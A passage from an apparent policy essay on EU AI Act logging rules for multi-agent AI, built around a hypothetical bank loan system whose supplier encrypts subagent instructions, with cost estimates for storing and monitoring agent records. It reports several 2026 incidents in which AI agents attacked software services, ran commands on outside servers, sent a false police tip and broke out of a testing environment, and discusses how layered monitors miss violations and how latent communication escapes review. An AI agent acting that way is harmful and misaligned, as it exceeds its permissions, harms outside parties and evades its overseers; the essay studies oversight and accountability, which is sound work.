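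Official guidance could settle the question. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include the logging rules. The EU wants guidance and standards to be available in time for companies to comply. The Omnibus also lists "Agentic AI" among emerging technologies, but in an annex about the bodies that certify AI systems, which does not affect what a log contains.

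### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's loan system has a lead agent and several subagents, and the system's supplier encrypts the tasks the lead agent gives them, as OpenAI does in Codex. A woman applies for a loan and the system recommends refusing her. The log shows that a subagent read her employment history and reported a high risk. The lead agent may have asked it to check whether her income would cover the repayments. Or it may have written, "Treat any gap in employment as a sign of unreliability", which would count against women who had taken time off to have children. Unless the subagent's report mentions a gap, the readable part of the log could be the same in both cases.

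The log complies on the narrow reading because it records when the lead agent delegated the task, what the subagent looked up and what it reported. The bank could still discover the unfair rule by comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar incomes. The log fails on the broad reading because the bank can't use it to identify the instruction that created the risk.

The bank might argue that the ciphertext is a record of the instruction. That could be enough to identify a risk if the supplier agreed to decrypt the text on request. But the ciphertext is of little use for the two monitoring purposes, because the Act makes the bank responsible for monitoring and the bank can't read the text. The bank would also struggle to explain in the instructions for use how its staff should interpret a log entry that only the supplier can decrypt.

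The retention rules don't solve this problem, because Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the company's control, and the bank controls the encrypted file but not the readable version. It could keep the file for six months, as the Act requires, and still be unable to find out why the system refused the loan.

A more useful provision is Article 25(4), which requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaching this duty, in a category for which Vaughan gives a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bank could use the agreement to ask for readable copies of the instructions. But Article 25 also protects trade secrets, so the supplier might instead offer to decrypt individual messages after a complaint. Given this uncertainty, a bank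 would be unwise to build a new loan system around instructions it can't read.

#### What a regulator could ask for

The European Commission's AI Office can order a company it supervises to provide access to its AI system, explain it and retain data. It can also appoint outside auditors. The office supervises many systems for which the same company developed both the model and the product built on it. If OpenAI sold a multi-agent recruitment system, for example, the office could probably obtain the readable instructions that OpenAI's customers can't see. National financial supervisors would normally supervise the bank's loan system.

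These powers don't automatically extend to coding tools. Annex III covers systems that assess credit, and writing the software for such a system is a different use, so the bank's programmers could probably write the loan system with Codex without making Codex high-risk. Vaughan, however, thinks it is easy to argue that a coding tool is high-risk if a team uses it to build financial systems or the software in medical devices.

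### Storing the records and reading them

Suppose the bank handles 1,000 applications a day, and each application leaves 40,000 tokens of text in the record of each of the five agents:

1,000 runs × 5 agents × 40,000 tokens = 200 million tokens a day

At about four bytes a token, the records take up 0.8 gigabytes a day, or 144 gigabytes over the six-month minimum of roughly 180 days. If having a model read them costs $2 per million tokens, reading every record once costs $400 a day. This table compares costs for a 30-day month. The storage price, the reviewers' wages and the number of flagged runs are invented.

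| Task | Amount | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Store 180 days of records at $0.02 per gigabyte per month | 144 gigabytes | About $3 |
| Have a model read every record once | 200 million tokens a day | $12,000 |
| Have people review 50 flagged runs a day, half an hour each, at $40 an hour | 25 hours a day | $30,000 |

Even five years of records would take up less than 1.5 terabytes and cost about $29 a month to store. Reading them could easily cost more than the table shows, as it leaves out the text that the reviewing model writes. The auditor in Ma and colleagues' office workflows used about 357,000 input tokens per run. At the same price per token, 1,000 such reviews a day would cost $714.

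A person would take about ten hours to read the 200,000 tokens from one application, and a day's records would take 10,000 hours. People couldn't read everything, so the bank needs either a model that flags suspicious runs or a way of choosing which runs people should read.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, an article on the policy site Tech Policy Press, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) also use a bank as their example. The bank's agents verify new clients' identities, fetch their credit histories and flag compliance risks. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractically expensive for the bank to retain and process logs of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. The calculation above suggests that they are wrong about retention, at least for text, but may be right about processing. They also point out that the data is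 spread among companies that don't share it, which is the same problem the loan bank has with its supplier.

#### Anthropic's 20%

Srikumar and Nguyen report that real-time checking can raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. They attribute the figure to Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which detect policy violations in a model's outputs. Anthropic has since cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that looks risky.

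The 20% figure is therefore for an older version of a system that checks outputs, not for reading several agents' full run records. For the bank, the percentage added by review depends mainly on what it pays for the agents. Spending $400 a day on review adds 20% if the agents cost $2,000 a day and 50% if they cost $800.

The bank could try the same two-stage approach. A small model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read everything for $20 a day. If it flagged 5% of the runs, the better model, at $2 per million tokens, could read those for another $20, reducing the daily bill from $400 to $40. But the better model would not read any violations that the small one failed to flag. If the small model flags 80% of violations and the better model recognizes 80% of those, the bank catches only 64%.

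#### What to store and what to read

Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor high-stakes agents more closely than low-stakes ones, such as agents that summarize meetings, and advise against logging every reasoning step and tool call. They compare selective logging to network security, where companies may record only one in every 1,000 data packets.

Storage is so cheap that the bank would do better to keep every message between agents and read only a selection chosen in this way. If it kept just one loan record in 1,000, it would almost certainly have nothing on the woman who complained.

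The main argument against keeping everything is privacy, because loan records contain people's incomes and debts and could be stolen. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agents' records, with rules from the start on what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it.

Human review is also difficult to speed up. Someone who checks a flagged loan has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of lending. Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout.

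### Capability and scrutability

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds*, an article written with Cullen O'Keefe for the legal publication Lawfare, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not come "at the expense of AI scrutability". Scrutability is how well people can examine what a system does and why.

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Winter and O'Keefe cite other incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of another company's testing environment and hacked several companies.

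These incidents show why investigators need good records, but holding a company accountable doesn't always require access to its agents' reasoning. The companies' logs were enough to connect OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack. The bank has duties under the AI Act whether or not it can read its agents' instructions, and statistics on its loan refusals could reveal discrimination. The reasoning is more useful for finding out why agents did something, which the company needs to know to prevent a repeat.

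Accountability also depends more on readable reasoning for some kinds of harm than for others. The Frontier Model Forum expects monitoring a model's reasoning to help most against harms that require complex reasoning, because current models can't reason at length without writing their reasoning down. An attack that lasts several days is one such harm. A model that marks down a loan applicant for a gap in employment may not need to write anything first. Winter's argument is therefore stronger for the incidents in the article than for an unfair loan decision.

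Encryption is a partial exception to the argument, because the supplier could show the readable text to an authority. The law could then restore accountability by requiring access, without any change to the model, but this wouldn't work for latent communication.

However, Winter's principle would be too strict as an absolute rule, because almost any added capability can make a system somewhat harder to examine. Even one more subagent gives an investigator another set of messages to follow. The externally verified reports that Redwood Research proposes are more practical, because outside scientists could use them to judge whether a gain in performance is worth the added difficulty of examining the system.

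A bank, for example, can wait a few minutes for a loan assessment, so it would gain little from the speed of a system like LatentMAS and would lose the instructions it might need after a complaint. The trade could be worth making for characters in a video game, which have to respond immediately and rarely do harm.
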